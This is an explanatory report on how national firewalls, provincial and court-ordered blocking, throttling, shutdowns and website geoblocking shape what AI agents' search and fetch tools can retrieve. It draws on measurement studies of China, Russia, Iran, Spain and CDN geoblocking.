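# How Censorship, Geoblocking and Search Localization Change What AI Agents Can Retrieve

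## How an AI agent gets a web page, and who handles it on the way

An AI agent is an AI system that searches the web and opens pages by itself to complete a task. For example, when a user asks ChatGPT or Claude about last week's news, the agent looks for pages, reads a few and writes an answer with links. A good deal of web reading now happens this way. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that page requests triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold over 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The paper adds that few people go on to the sources once they have an answer.

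The user mostly depends on what the agent managed to retrieve. An agent can retrieve different pages for the same question depending on the country the request leaves from, the networks that carry it and the search engine that ranks the results. Each of these differences arises at a machine that somebody runs, and the easiest way to find those machines is to follow one request.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether a fire at a chemical plant killed anyone, and the best account is a newspaper article at news.example/fire.

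### The search

The language model inside an agent can't connect to the web itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude decides that a question needs a search and writes a query. Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs call the model) then runs the query and returns a list of results with the address, title, age and content of each page. Finding a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more.

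The list comes from a search index, a sorted collection of pages that the search company gathered and stored earlier. Google divides its work into crawling (discovering and downloading pages), indexing (analyzing and storing them) and serving (matching a query to the stored pages). Serving takes the searcher's location and device into account. Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any given page. The fire article can therefore be online and working but missing from every list the agent gets.

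A search service can get a user's location in two ways. The application can state it (the declared location), and Anthropic's search tool has a setting for this that covers city, region, country and time zone. The service can also infer it from the IP address the request comes from (the network location). The two can differ, for instance when an application declares Istanbul but the request comes from a data center in Virginia.

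### The download

If the article appears and the model picks it, either a browser or a fetcher opens the address. A fetcher is a program, usually in the AI company's data center, that downloads pages for the agent. Both follow the same steps.

Computers reach each other by numeric IP address, so the fetcher first has to look up the address for news.example. The domain name system (DNS) is the shared directory of names and addresses. The fetcher asks a resolver, a server that finds the address in DNS and stores it for a while. On a home connection, the user's internet provider usually runs the resolver, though users can switch to a public one. Traditional DNS lookups are unencrypted, so any network they pass through can read them.

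Once it has the address, the fetcher opens a connection using TCP (Transmission Control Protocol). The two machines first exchange three short messages, then number the data they send so that the receiver can put it in order and the sender can resend anything lost. The data travels in packets, which pass through the internet provider at one end, often several networks in between, and the provider at the other end. Each packet carries the sender's and receiver's addresses unencrypted, because the equipment that forwards it needs them.

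The fetcher then sets up an encrypted connection using TLS (transport layer security), which the "s" in "https" indicates. TLS scrambles the traffic so that only the two ends can read it, and it lets the fetcher check which server it has reached. For this check, the fetcher uses a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (an organization that browsers trust for this purpose) vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to news.example. A machine impersonating the newspaper can't normally produce such a certificate.

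This protection has a gap because the browser or fetcher normally names the site in plain text in its opening message. One address often hosts many websites, so the server needs this name, called the server name indication (SNI), to know which certificate to present before encryption is fully set up. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) defines a newer standard that hides the SNI by encrypting the opening message. Even then, Rescorla and colleagues warn, an unencrypted DNS lookup or the server's address may reveal the site.

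TLS does hide the rest of the web address. An internet provider can see that somebody is connecting to news.example, but not that they are requesting the page /fire. Unless the provider can decrypt the traffic, it can't easily block one article without blocking the whole site.

The fetcher sends its request inside the encrypted connection using HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages. The response starts with a status code, such as 200 for success. Chen and colleagues sort the common failures by whether a program should try again. They class 403 (forbidden) and 404 (not found) as permanent, so retrying is pointless, and 500 (server error), 503 (service unavailable) and 429 (too many requests) as temporary.

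The server that sends this code may not be the newspaper's. Many sites use a content delivery network, or CDN, a company whose servers around the world pass on a site's pages or store copies close to visitors. The encrypted connection often ends at the CDN, which can then read and change what passes through. The changes can be trivial, as when Chen and colleagues put a test site behind Cloudflare and one technical header sent by their server never reached visitors. A CDN can also control which requests reach a site. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site owners can let ChatGPT's remote browser through CDNs such as Akamai and Cloudflare, which check a cryptographic signature on each request and apply the owner's rule.

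Last, software turns the page into something the model can read. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes an API that retrieves the page's text and passes it to Claude with the time of retrieval. The API may return a stored copy instead of a fresh one, and it doesn't support pages that a browser has to assemble by running JavaScript. So the model can get less than a person would see at the same address, even when nobody has tried to hide anything.

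### Whose network the request uses

A local agent uses a browser that runs on the user's own device and network. ChatGPT offers both local and remote browsing. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a local browser inside the Mac or Windows app, and ChatGPT can also work in the user's regular Chrome. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the remote version, which runs on a separate computer in the cloud and keeps going after the user closes the laptop.

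Suppose a user is in a country whose internet providers block news.example. A local agent sends its lookup through the user's provider, like any other program on that computer. The provider's resolver may return a false address. If the lookup succeeds, a filter can still read news.example in the SNI and cut the connection. In either case, the agent can't retrieve the page, and neither could the user.

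With a server-side fetcher, the user's internet provider carries only encrypted traffic between the user and the AI company. That traffic contains no DNS lookup or SNI naming news.example, because a data center, perhaps on another continent, requests the article from the newspaper. The national firewall therefore has no request for the article to inspect, and the user can read a summary of an article that their own browser can't open.

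This doesn't always work. The country can block the AI service as a whole. If the newspaper's server is inside the country, the fetcher's request has to cross the border, and Hall, Aaron and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, list international gateways among the places where censors filter traffic in both directions. They also note that lookups by people outside a censoring country occasionally pass through equipment the censor controls, and fail. Court orders and providers in the data center's own country can also restrict what the fetcher reaches.

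Browsing from a data center can also make a page harder to reach. OpenAI warns that a website may block the cloud browser even when the site works normally in the user's own browser. Websites can recognize automated visitors, many of which come from the address ranges of a few big cloud companies. But Chen and colleagues traced the requests of xAI, the maker of Grok, to more than a thousand networks. An agent's report that a page is unavailable means little unless the reader knows the request's vantage point, meaning the network and country it was sent from.

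### Where somebody can step in

Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, walk through a plain request for one page and list eight ways to stop it. Three act on the machines at the two ends, four keep packets from getting through in one direction or the other, and one makes the DNS servers give a wrong address. Their list stops at the download. An agent also depends on a search index and a model, which makes the full list longer. Starting from the network and working toward the model, the points are these:

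1. The network. Whoever runs the resolver, the internet provider or the international gateway can block a connection, slow it down or send it elsewhere.
2. The website, including its host and its CDN. It can refuse visitors by country or by type, or show different visitors different pages.
3. The search engine. It can leave a page out of the index, drop it from the results in one country, or rank it where no agent will look.
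4. The AI service. Its fetcher can decline an address, cut a long page short or reuse an old copy. The model can refuse the question or answer only part of it.
5. The training data. The model learned from a collection of text that somebody gathered long before the user asked anything. Whatever was missing or slanted in that collection shapes how the model reads everything else.

A few cases fall outside this order. Hall and colleagues include censorship software on personal devices and filters run by schools and employers, which restrict a local agent as they do its user. They also include certificate authorities, which a government can force to issue false certificates.

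A website's owner can leave it open at some of these points and close it at others. OpenAI runs one robot that collects pages for search, another that collects pages for training, and a third agent that opens a page when a user's question requires it. The owner can allow the search robot and block the training one. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists the same three types for Anthropic. A model's apparent lack of information about a newspaper is therefore poor evidence that a search would fail to find it.

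### Why "interference" and not "censorship"

Barnes and colleagues name governments, courts, companies, network operators and individual users among those who set blocking policies. The reasons for blocking include stopping attacks, restricting illegal material and making hotel guests pay for Wi-Fi. Barnes and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether any given block is lawful or ethical, since that depends on the place and the person judging.

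The same techniques are also used for different purposes. Some Chinese networks return false DNS answers for censored sites. Hall and colleagues find that DNS blocking is also common across Europe, where it is used against child abuse material, online gambling and copyright infringement. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes Indian providers that tamper with DNS or read the SNI to block several thousand websites on legal orders from the central government or the courts. A company blocking visitors to comply with sanctions law can use the same address check as a broadcaster that holds the rights to a film in only one country.

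The agent sees only a failed lookup or a closed connection, and it usually can't tell whether a ministry, a film studio's lawyers or an employer was responsible. At most, it can hope to establish interference, which here means any blocking, redirection or alteration of traffic between the agent and the website, whatever the motive or legality. (Hall and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the step at which a censor acts on traffic it has already identified.) Calling the interference censorship requires further evidence that a state imposed or required it. A crashed server is neither interference nor censorship. A website's own refusal to serve visitors from certain countries has a separate name, geoblocking.

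### Missing evidence and altered evidence

Evidence is missing when a page, or part of one, never reaches the model. It is altered when the text that reaches the model differs from what the publisher published. Of the two, an agent has a fair chance of noticing only missing evidence, and only if it requested the page by its address.

If Claude requests news.example/fire and the download fails, Anthropic's fetch tool returns an error. One code, "url_not_accessible", covers HTTP failures in general, so a deleted article and a refused visitor can look alike, but the agent can still tell that the request failed. It gets no such signal when a search engine leaves the article out of its results. Anthropic's search tool returns an empty list and no error when a query matches no pages. More often, the list would contain other articles about the fire and look complete. Zhang and Sastry draw a similar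 distinction between hard chokepoints, where the restriction is explicit and people notice it, and soft ones, which are subtle, such as search engines with silently manipulated rankings.

Encryption limits how much altered evidence a network can produce. If a forged DNS answer sends the fetcher to the wrong server, that server won't have a valid certificate for news.example, and a fetcher that checks certificates will stop with an error. The agent is then missing evidence, which is less misleading than having altered evidence. A different page can still arrive with a normal status code if the site is unencrypted, if a false certificate is used, or if the agent runs on a company network whose computers are set up to trust the company's own filter. That page may be a block page, which is shown in place of the requested page and says or implies that access is barred. An agent can catch this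 if it reads the text with some suspicion. Otherwise, it will use the notice in its answer as though it were the article.

Encryption doesn't prevent the website, its CDN, the search engine or the AI service from changing the text, because they handle it before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. If one of them changes the number of dead in the fire article from eleven to none, the certificate is still valid, the status code is still 200 and the text still reads normally, so an agent can't detect the change from that copy alone.

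## How national firewalls and internet providers block or alter a connection

Most network blocking relies on deep packet inspection (DPI), in which equipment along the route reads traffic as it passes. Xue, Huremagic and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities*, distinguish two ways of installing this equipment. An in-path device is part of the route, so it can drop or change packets. An on-path device only receives a copy of the traffic, so it can't stop packets, but it can send its own with a forged sender address. If a device drops packets, the fetcher gets no response and eventually times out, whereas forged packets give it an immediate error or a wrong answer.

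Neither failure usually comes with an explanation. Xue and colleagues cite data from Censored Planet, a project that tests for blocking worldwide, in which block pages bearing an equipment maker's name fell by more than 85% over six years. Less recognizable methods replaced them, such as silently dropping traffic or forging signals to end the connection. Many makers stopped identifying their devices after lawsuits exposed the role of Western products in state censorship. The spread of encryption also contributed, because a device can't insert a block page into an encrypted connection. An agent that looks only for block pages will miss a lot of blocking.

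### False answers to DNS lookups

Blocking can begin when the fetcher looks up the site's address. A provider can set its own resolver to give false answers for certain names, but users can avoid this by switching to another resolver. DNS injection is harder to avoid because a device on the route reads every unencrypted lookup, whichever resolver it is going to, and sends a forged answer when it finds a forbidden name.

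When a user looks up the internet address of a blocked site, China's national filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, sends a forged answer. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) explains that the firewall can't remove the real answer. But the firewall is usually closer to the user than the server sending the real answer, so the forged one arrives first and the user's computer accepts it.

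False DNS answers vary by country. Some censors return "no such name", which looks like a misspelled address. Iran, South Korea and Kuwait have returned addresses that lead to a block page. The Great Firewall returns working addresses that belong to somebody else. Hoang and colleagues collected 1,781 of these IPv4 addresses, and 44% belonged to Facebook. An agent sent to one of the Facebook addresses will get a certificate error over HTTPS, or perhaps a Facebook error page over an unencrypted connection.

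Hoang and colleagues measured DNS censorship by China's firewall with a system called GFWatch. It sent lookups toward machines in China that run no DNS service, so any answer had to come from the firewall. Between April and December 2020 it tested 534 million domain names and found 311,000 that the firewall censored. About 41,000 of those were unrelated sites whose names happened to contain a forbidden string. For example, the rule against torproject.org, an anonymity network's site, also blocked mentorproject.org. Hoang, Dalek and colleagues (2024) later found, in *GFWeb*, that the firewall's operators had corrected nine of the ten worst of these rules.

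The firewall also forges answers to lookups from abroad, which can send fetchers in other countries to the wrong site. In August 2020 GFWatch detected forged answers for www.beian.gov.cn, a Chinese government site where website owners check their licenses. The site worked inside China, but the researchers reached a Facebook error page when they tried it from an uncensored network abroad. All the servers that hold the site's official DNS records are in China, so every lookup from abroad crosses the firewall. About 32,000 of the blocked names also had all their official DNS records on servers in China.

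Resolvers then store the forged answers and pass them on. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues found forged records for 77,000 censored names in popular public resolvers, including 74,715 in Google's and 71,560 in Cloudflare's. These counts date from 2020, and the operators may have removed the records since. The Chinese firewall can still stop a fetcher in Virginia from opening a Chinese page in this way, even though neither the user nor the AI company is in China. Forged records may also affect search. A company that sorts websites into categories listed 40% of the blocked names as "newly observed", and the researchers suspect that its crawlers couldn't get the correct addresses. A search engine whose crawler had the same problem would leave those pages out of its index.

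### Blocked addresses and forged resets

A provider can also block by IP address. Its equipment reads the destination on each packet and drops packets for the addresses on a list. The agent's connection attempt times out, just as it would if the server were switched off. The block works even when the site's name is encrypted. But it affects every site at the address, and a CDN can put thousands of sites behind one address.

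Filtering by name is more precise. If a lookup succeeds, the Great Firewall checks the site's name again when the connection opens. It reads the name from the "Host" line of the request on an unencrypted connection, or from the Server Name Indication (SNI) field on an encrypted one. When it finds a forbidden name, it sends three forged reset packets to each end. A reset is the ordinary TCP signal for ending a connection at once, so both computers close the connection and the fetcher reports "connection reset". The timing is a slight clue to blocking, because the reset arrives after the server has accepted the connection but before any page data.

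Retrying immediately after an HTTP reset doesn't help, because the firewall keeps interfering for about 90 seconds with connections from the same address to the same server and port. Hoang, Dalek and colleagues also found about 1,000 names that, on encrypted connections, cause the firewall to drop packets for up to 350 seconds. During that time, a request for a harmless site on the same server also fails, so an agent could easily conclude that the server is down.

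The GFWeb measurement system tested 1.02 billion names between February 2022 and September 2023. It found that China's filter for unencrypted HTTP blocked 943,000 registered names and its SNI filter blocked only 55,000. Of the names that stayed blocked for at least three months, about 7,100 were on all three blocklists (DNS, HTTP and SNI), while 21,800 were on the DNS and HTTP lists but not the SNI list. A single successful or failed request therefore doesn't show whether China blocks a site. An agent in China that gets the correct address from an encrypted DNS service may load the page, or may have its connection reset.

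More than 98% of the blocked names ranked outside the 100,000 most popular sites, so a test of popular websites would miss nearly all of them. An agent researching a narrow subject may need small sites like these.

Some domain names trigger China's firewall only when the request comes from inside the country. In *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) tested the 10,000 most popular domain names in July 2024. The firewall blocked about 479 of them for requests leaving China and 411 for requests coming in. It blocked google.com, nyt.com and docker.com only for outgoing requests, so a researcher who tested only from outside China would have wrongly listed them as open.

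The firewall also blocks AI services. During 2023, GFWeb detected new blocks on chat.openai.com, huggingface.co and a wave of sites with "GPT" in their names. The blocking began around the time China published draft rules for generative AI, and Hoang and colleagues interpret it partly as protection for domestic companies. The timing fits, but the motive can't be inferred from a blocklist alone, and the blocking also kept out chatbots whose answers the state doesn't control.

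### Filtering QUIC

QUIC is a newer way to open an encrypted connection. It uses UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP that sends packets without first setting up a connection. Cloudflare estimated in 2024 that more than 30% of web requests used QUIC. QUIC encrypts the opening message, which contains the SNI, but because the two ends haven't yet agreed on a secret key, they use a temporary key that anyone can calculate from the same packet and the published standard. This protects against some kinds of forgery, but a network that calculates the key can still read the site's name.

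*Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, by Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, reports that the Great Firewall has blocked QUIC connections based on the server name (SNI) since April 7, 2024. The firewall decrypts the first packet and checks the name. If the name is forbidden, it drops everything else the user sends to that server and port for 180 seconds. The first packet and the server's replies still get through, so the agent's connection starts and then stalls, with no error message. A browser will typically fall back to TCP, where the older SNI filter applies.

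Decrypting so many packets takes computing power, and the firewall doesn't always keep up. Zohaib and colleagues sent test connections from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou for a week and found the most blocking in the early morning and the least during the day, when traffic is heavy. The filter also can't reassemble an opening message that is split over several packets, and Chrome's opening messages have been too large for one packet since September 2024. A local agent might be able to open a page at noon but not at 4 a.m., or in one browser but not another, without any change in policy.

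To allow for this, Zohaib and colleagues tested at night and repeated each test ten times. Between October 2024 and January 2025 they found 58,207 names, out of nearly seven million, that the firewall had blocked over QUIC at some point. About a third of those sites didn't support QUIC at all. In one week of January 2025 they also tested the older filters on the same names:

| What the filter reads | Names blocked |
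|---|---|
| DNS lookup | 106,973 |
| Host line of an unencrypted request | 105,488 |
| SNI over TCP | 102,216 |
| SNI over QUIC (October 2024 to January 2025) | 58,207 |

Only 40,447 names were on all four lists. The SNI list is nearly as long as the unencrypted one here, but it was only a small fraction as long in GFWeb's results. The firewall may have extended its SNI filter after 2023, as the GFWeb researchers expected. But GFWeb tested far more names, many of them obscure, and counted them differently, so the two studies can't show how much the list grew.

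Other governments have blocked QUIC more crudely. In March 2022 Russia's filters dropped connections to any site if they used the main version of QUIC on the usual web port and the packet was above a certain size. In December 2024 Uzbekistan blocked QUIC connections that used Encrypted Client Hello, the standard that keeps censors from reading the site's name (the SNI).

The Great Firewall now applies this QUIC filter only to connections that start inside China. Its blocking of incoming QUIC traffic became inconsistent in September 2024, and a timeline from Zohaib and colleagues shows that it had stopped by March 2025.

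### Provincial filtering in Henan

Wu and colleagues found that Henan, a Chinese province of nearly 100 million people, has a firewall in addition to the national one. It inspects traffic leaving the province, even when that traffic is going to another part of China. They tested it from servers they rented in Henan, where people began reporting in August 2023 that they couldn't open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. Researchers had long described Chinese filtering as centrally run, with the same rules everywhere and the equipment near the national border.

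The Henan device reads the Host line and the SNI, like the national firewall, but sends a single reset, and only to the user's side. That packet contains an unusual ten bytes of data, which allowed the researchers to tell the two systems apart. The Henan device was also two steps closer to their server along the route and responded in about 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 18 for the national firewall.

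The Henan firewall blocked 4.2 million domain names during the study, which ran from November 2023 to March 2025 with a seven-month gap. RFA's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025) puts the national firewall's total at 741,542. The comparison overstates how thorough Henan's censors were, because the provincial list changed often and part of its length came from rules that covered whole families of names, such as everything ending in .com.au.

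The device acted only on packets with the shortest possible TCP header, the block of control information at the front. On an American university network, about 19% of TLS packets had a header that short. If traffic in Henan is similar, the firewall may miss about four in five of the connections it is meant to stop. Two agents on the same Henan network could get different results because their operating systems format packets differently.

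The extent of provincial filtering is uncertain. Wu and colleagues found none when they tested from six cities outside Henan (Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing, Guangzhou, Nanjing and Chengdu), and within Henan they could measure only one provider, China Unicom. A network engineer in neighboring Hebei told RFA that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang had run similar systems for at least four years, but the researchers did not test those regions. A test in one province may not be enough for an agent to conclude that a site is blocked throughout China.

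### Why a provider can block an encrypted page but not rewrite it

A network device can block a page if it can read the site's name or address, which TLS normally leaves readable, and can drop or forge packets. Changing the page requires the encryption keys, because TLS adds a check value to each piece of data, computed with a key that only the two ends have. If a provider alters even one character, the check fails and the fetcher closes the connection, so the page is blocked instead of changed.

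Unencrypted pages lack this protection. GFWeb's servers in China were hosted by two large companies, Aliyun and QCloud, whose equipment intercepted unencrypted requests for sites without a Chinese license and redirected them to a warning page. Each company did this for about seven million registered domain names, and QCloud did it even for example.com, which is reserved for use in examples. Hoang and colleagues say this shouldn't count as state censorship because the hosting companies do it. But the companies are enforcing a state licensing rule, so it is at least a borderline case.

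China Telecom, a state-owned provider, redirected people to a page that warned of fraud and told them to install a government app. GFWeb recorded 2.3 million attempted redirections involving 478,000 domain names. The researchers found no pattern in the names, and fewer than half had a working address. Users had also reported the same redirection on baidu.com, China's main search engine. An agent that took the warning literally would report that Baidu was suspected of fraud.

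According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), Iran's filter answers forbidden unencrypted requests with status code 403, which normally means that the website itself has refused. An agent that trusts the code will wrongly conclude that the publisher refused the request.

Networks can also add material to a page. Comcast, an American provider, inserted its own advertisements into unencrypted pages on its public Wi-Fi in 2014. In 2015 researchers discovered a Chinese system that inserted scripts into unencrypted traffic to make visitors' browsers attack other websites. They named it the Great Cannon. A fetcher that extracts only text will usually discard a script, but the text of an inserted advertisement can still reach the model.

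The main exception for encrypted pages arises when a government persuades people to install its own root certificate, the master certificate an authority uses to vouch for all others. The government can then issue a certificate for any site, pose as that site, decrypt the traffic and pass it on without triggering a browser warning. Kazakhstan tried this in July 2019, when providers told customers to install a state certificate. Officials said it would protect people from fraud and hacking. Researchers found that the system intercepted connections to a few dozen sites, mainly social networks and Google services. The government stopped after about three weeks, and Google, Mozilla and Apple then made their browsers reject the certificate. Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020 with a new certificate, which the browser makers also rejected.

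A server-side fetcher abroad would not have trusted the Kazakh certificate, but a local agent on a computer with the certificate installed could have received an altered page that passed every security check. The method would have allowed Kazakhstan to change the text of pages, though its known purpose was surveillance and there is no public evidence that such changes were made.

### Throttling and whitelists in Russia

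Russia has thousands of private internet providers, and for years each filtered in its own way. A 2019 law added a central system by requiring providers to install DPI devices, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU, which the communications regulator Roskomnadzor controls remotely. The stated purpose was to keep the Russian internet working if foreign powers tried to cut it off, but the devices also let the regulator change what people across the country can open online without involving the providers.

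In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the devices to throttle Twitter, which it said had failed to remove illegal content. Throttling slows a connection without cutting it. The devices read the SNI and held matching connections to about 130 to 150 kilobits per second, too slow for most pictures and video. The first rule matched any name containing "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening address, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com.

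Throttling is hard to prove because ordinary congestion also slows pages. It can also leave an agent with only part of a page. Cloudflare reported in June 2025 that Russian providers were letting through only about the first 16 kilobytes from sites on Cloudflare's network. That may cover a headline and an opening paragraph, and a fetcher that doesn't check whether the download is complete could pass the fragment to the model as the whole article.

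Russia has since applied whitelists to mobile internet, which block everything except approved services. From the spring of 2025, Russian authorities repeatedly shut off mobile internet in various regions, saying that Ukrainian drones used it for navigation. In September 2025 the digital ministry published a list of services that would keep working during these shutdowns, including government sites, the search company Yandex, the social network VK and large online shops. An agent running locally on a phone during a shutdown could get normal results from Yandex but fail to open nearly all of the foreign pages among them. If it answered from the pages that did open, it would be relying on sources that the state had approved.

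### Iran's shutdown of January 2026

Iran can go further because nearly all its international traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. Its filter normally works in layers, much like China's. It returns false DNS answers that lead to block pages, sends a 403 error on unencrypted connections, resets encrypted ones, and filters some UDP traffic.

As protests spread in late December 2025, people in parts of Tehran and several other cities began to experience outages and severe slowdowns on December 29, according to field reports collected by Aceto and colleagues. Phones showed a connection, but apps and pages didn't load. In Cloudflare's data, traffic classed as human fell to about 35% of its reference level by January 4, while the share from bots rose. A holiday on January 2 may explain some of the early drop. Aceto and colleagues think unreliable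 connections drove people away while programs kept retrying. Agents are programs too, so their success rate may be a poor guide to whether people can still use a network.

On January 8, Iran's internet traffic collapsed within a few hours. The state also cut much of the domestic network, including some landlines. About 98% of the usual Iranian addresses remained listed in the global routing tables, the shared directories that tell equipment where to send packets, but only about 3% responded to test messages. Filters at the edge of the country blocked the traffic, so anyone who checked only the routing tables would have thought Iran was online. A fetcher abroad would probably have timed out trying to open an Iranian newspaper hosted in the country.

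Aceto and colleagues date Iran's shutdown to January 8–18, but their timeline suggests that it lasted longer. Traffic returned on January 18, soon fell back to almost nothing, and began to recover substantially only on January 26. Even then, monitoring groups reported that traffic was at about a quarter of its earlier level and described a whitelist of approved services that included Google, Bing, GitHub and ChatGPT. If OpenAI accepted connections from Iran, its fetcher could still have read blocked foreign pages for people there.

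On February 28, 2026, as American and Israeli military operations began, Iran cut itself off from the internet again. Connectivity fell to around 1% of normal within a day, and the shutdown continued into early March. The government had defended similar restrictions during the war of June 2025 as protection against Israeli cyberattacks. Its critics point out that it also shut down the internet during the protests of 2019, 2022 and January 2026, when the country was not under foreign attack.

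### Court-ordered blocking and the sites it takes down by mistake

Democracies use many of the same techniques, usually with a court order or a published law behind them. Zhang and Sastry describe how Spanish providers used false DNS answers and DPI to block sites about the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, while the authorities seized some of the domain names under court warrants. In Brazil, a court ordered the social network X blocked after the company declined to appoint a legal representative, cutting off about 21 million users. In India, the same government order can have different effects because providers choose their own blocking methods. One study found that only the provider Jio read the SNI.

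In December 2024 a Barcelona court allowed LaLiga, Spain's professional football league, and the internet provider Telefónica to block pirate streams by IP address. Some of the streams used addresses that Cloudflare shares among many sites. From February 2025, Spanish providers blocked those addresses during matches, which also made unrelated businesses' sites, developers' tools and personal sites unreachable. LaLiga argued that Cloudflare was knowingly shielding pirates. Cloudflare and a group of security professionals asked the court to annul the order, but the court refused in March 2025.

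An agent connecting from Madrid might be unable to open a software manual on Saturday evening but able to open it on Sunday morning. It would probably record a server fault, even though the cause was blocking that is lawful in Spain and has nothing to do with the manual. A fetcher in another country would open the manual both times.

European courts have set some limits on blocking. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the freedom of expression of Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student. A Turkish court had wanted to block one website accused of insulting Atatürk's memory, but its order covered all of Google Sites, where Yıldırım kept his academic pages. In 2014 the European Union's highest court held that a provider can be ordered to block a site that infringes copyright, as long as the measures don't needlessly stop people from reaching lawful information.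 The Spanish dispute is largely about how much lawful content can be blocked under that standard.

Supporters of blocking say that the people who run illegal sites are often abroad and out of reach, so the provider is the only party a court can compel. Zhang and Sastry also accept that a government may have valid reasons to block, such as limiting disinformation in a tense period. Opponents say that blocklists are often secret, that the owners of wrongly blocked sites may never learn why their visitors disappeared, and that equipment bought for one purpose is easy to use for another. Secrecy matters most for agents, because an agent can report who blocked a page and on what grounds if the provider publishes its orders or shows an accurate block page, but not if the connection times out without explanation.

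### Symptoms and their innocent explanations

Ordinary faults can produce every symptom in this table, so a single failed request can't prove interference.

| Technique | What the agent sees | Innocent cause with the same symptom |
|---|---|---|
| False DNS answer: "no such name" | Name not found | Misspelled or expired name |
| False DNS answer: another company's address | Certificate error, or an unrelated company's error page | Site badly set up after a move to a new host |
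| Address blocking | Connection times out | Server switched off or overloaded |
| Forged reset after the SNI | "Connection reset" before any page data | Server crash or faulty network equipment |
| Continued blocking after a reset | Retries fail, then work minutes later | Short outage, or the server limiting repeated requests |
| QUIC filtering | Connection starts and stalls, or falls back to TCP | Office firewall that doesn't allow UDP |
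| Forged 403 on an unencrypted page | "Forbidden" | The website's own refusal |
| Redirect to a block page | A readable page, often with status 200, that isn't the article | Hotel Wi-Fi login page or an expired domain |
| Inserted advertisement or script | The article with extra material | The publisher's own advertising |
| Interception with a state root certificate | Certificate from an unfamiliar authority, with no warning if the device trusts it | Company security filter or antivirus program |
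| Throttling | Very slow or incomplete page | Congestion or a weak mobile signal |
| Whitelist | A few large services work and most other sites time out | Fault on an international link |
| National shutdown | Nearly every site and user in a country is unreachable | Cut cable or power failure |

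## How websites refuse visitors by country

A website can refuse a request even when no network along the way blocks it. A fetcher in a data center often avoids a national firewall, but it doesn't automatically avoid geoblocking. The website checks the IP address that the request comes from, so a page that opens for a user in Warsaw may not open for the fetcher in Virginia that retrieves pages for them.

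### From an address to a refusal

A web request doesn't state the visitor's country, so the server or its CDN looks up the IP address in a database that assigns ranges of addresses to places, then applies the owner's rule for that place. *403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules that site owners can set at Cloudflare. A rule can cover one address, a whole network or a country, and it can admit visitors, block them or make them pass a test such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs. The website doesn't receive the location that an application declares to a search tool, so an agent with an American IP address can get search results for Istanbul and then the American version of each page.

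The clearest refusals are error pages with status code 403. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Tschantz et al., 2018) found 524 sites with a Cloudflare notice that the owner "has banned the country or region your IP address is in". Other refusals are harder to recognize. A site's DNS servers can leave lookups from some countries unanswered, or its web server can do the same with connection attempts, so the agent gets only a failed lookup or a timeout. Some sites send a different page with the normal status code 200. *Network Responses to Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine in 2022* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman et al., 2023) found that Netflix and Spotify did this to visitors from Russia after they withdrew from the country. A site can also show nearly the same page everywhere but change the prices or leave out the login button. McDonald and colleagues didn't try to measure such changes.

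The location databases contain errors, and some companies encourage them. McDonald and colleagues avoided several popular VPN providers because these often altered the registration records of their addresses to influence where databases placed them. The researchers checked their own rented servers by visiting a page behind Cloudflare from each one and reading which country Cloudflare had assigned to it. Even when the country is correct, access can vary within it. Google's hosting service refused visitors from Crimea while serving the rest of Russia, so two tests "from Russia" could give different results.

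A VPN gives the site its server's IP address instead of the user's, so a user in Cuba can appear to be in Spain. But many sites recognize VPN and data-center addresses and treat them as suspicious, whatever country they are in.

### The first large count

*403 Forbidden* was the first wide-scale measurement of geoblocking. McDonald and colleagues sent requests through Luminati, a service that passes traffic through the home computers of people who use a free VPN. To protect those people, the researchers removed sensitive and censored sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular, which left 8,003. They requested each home page three times from each of 177 countries.

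Refusal pages tend to be short, so the researchers looked for responses at least 30% shorter than the longest version of the same page. They found 24,381 such responses in the 20 countries with the most blocking. Software sorted these into 119 groups by wording, which the researchers read to find the standard refusal pages of CDNs and hosting companies. They counted only the five kinds of page that gave location as the reason, and only if a site returned one in at least 80% of 23 attempts. The length test caught just 58% of known block pages and similar notices, so an agent shouldn't rely on length to detect them.

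McDonald and colleagues found 100 sites that refused visitors from at least one country. They then tested a sample of 6,180 CDN and hosting customers from the top million sites and compared their results with Cloudflare's records.

| Country | Popular sites refusing it (of 8,003) | Sampled customers refusing it (of 6,180) | Cloudflare's enterprise customers blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 71 | 168 | 13.7% |
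| Iran | 67 | 178 | 15.6% |
| Sudan | 66 | 169 | 13.6% |
| Cuba | 66 | 165 | Not listed |
| China | 11 | 34 | 3.1% |
| Russia | 10 | 28 | 4.9% |

Russia was among the most refused countries, but sites refused its visitors far less often than those from the four countries under American sanctions. Much of the gap came from Google's App Engine hosting service, which refused visitors from sanctioned countries on every site it hosted and accounted for 44 of the 71 refusals in Syria. The owners of those sites may never have made a decision about Syria.

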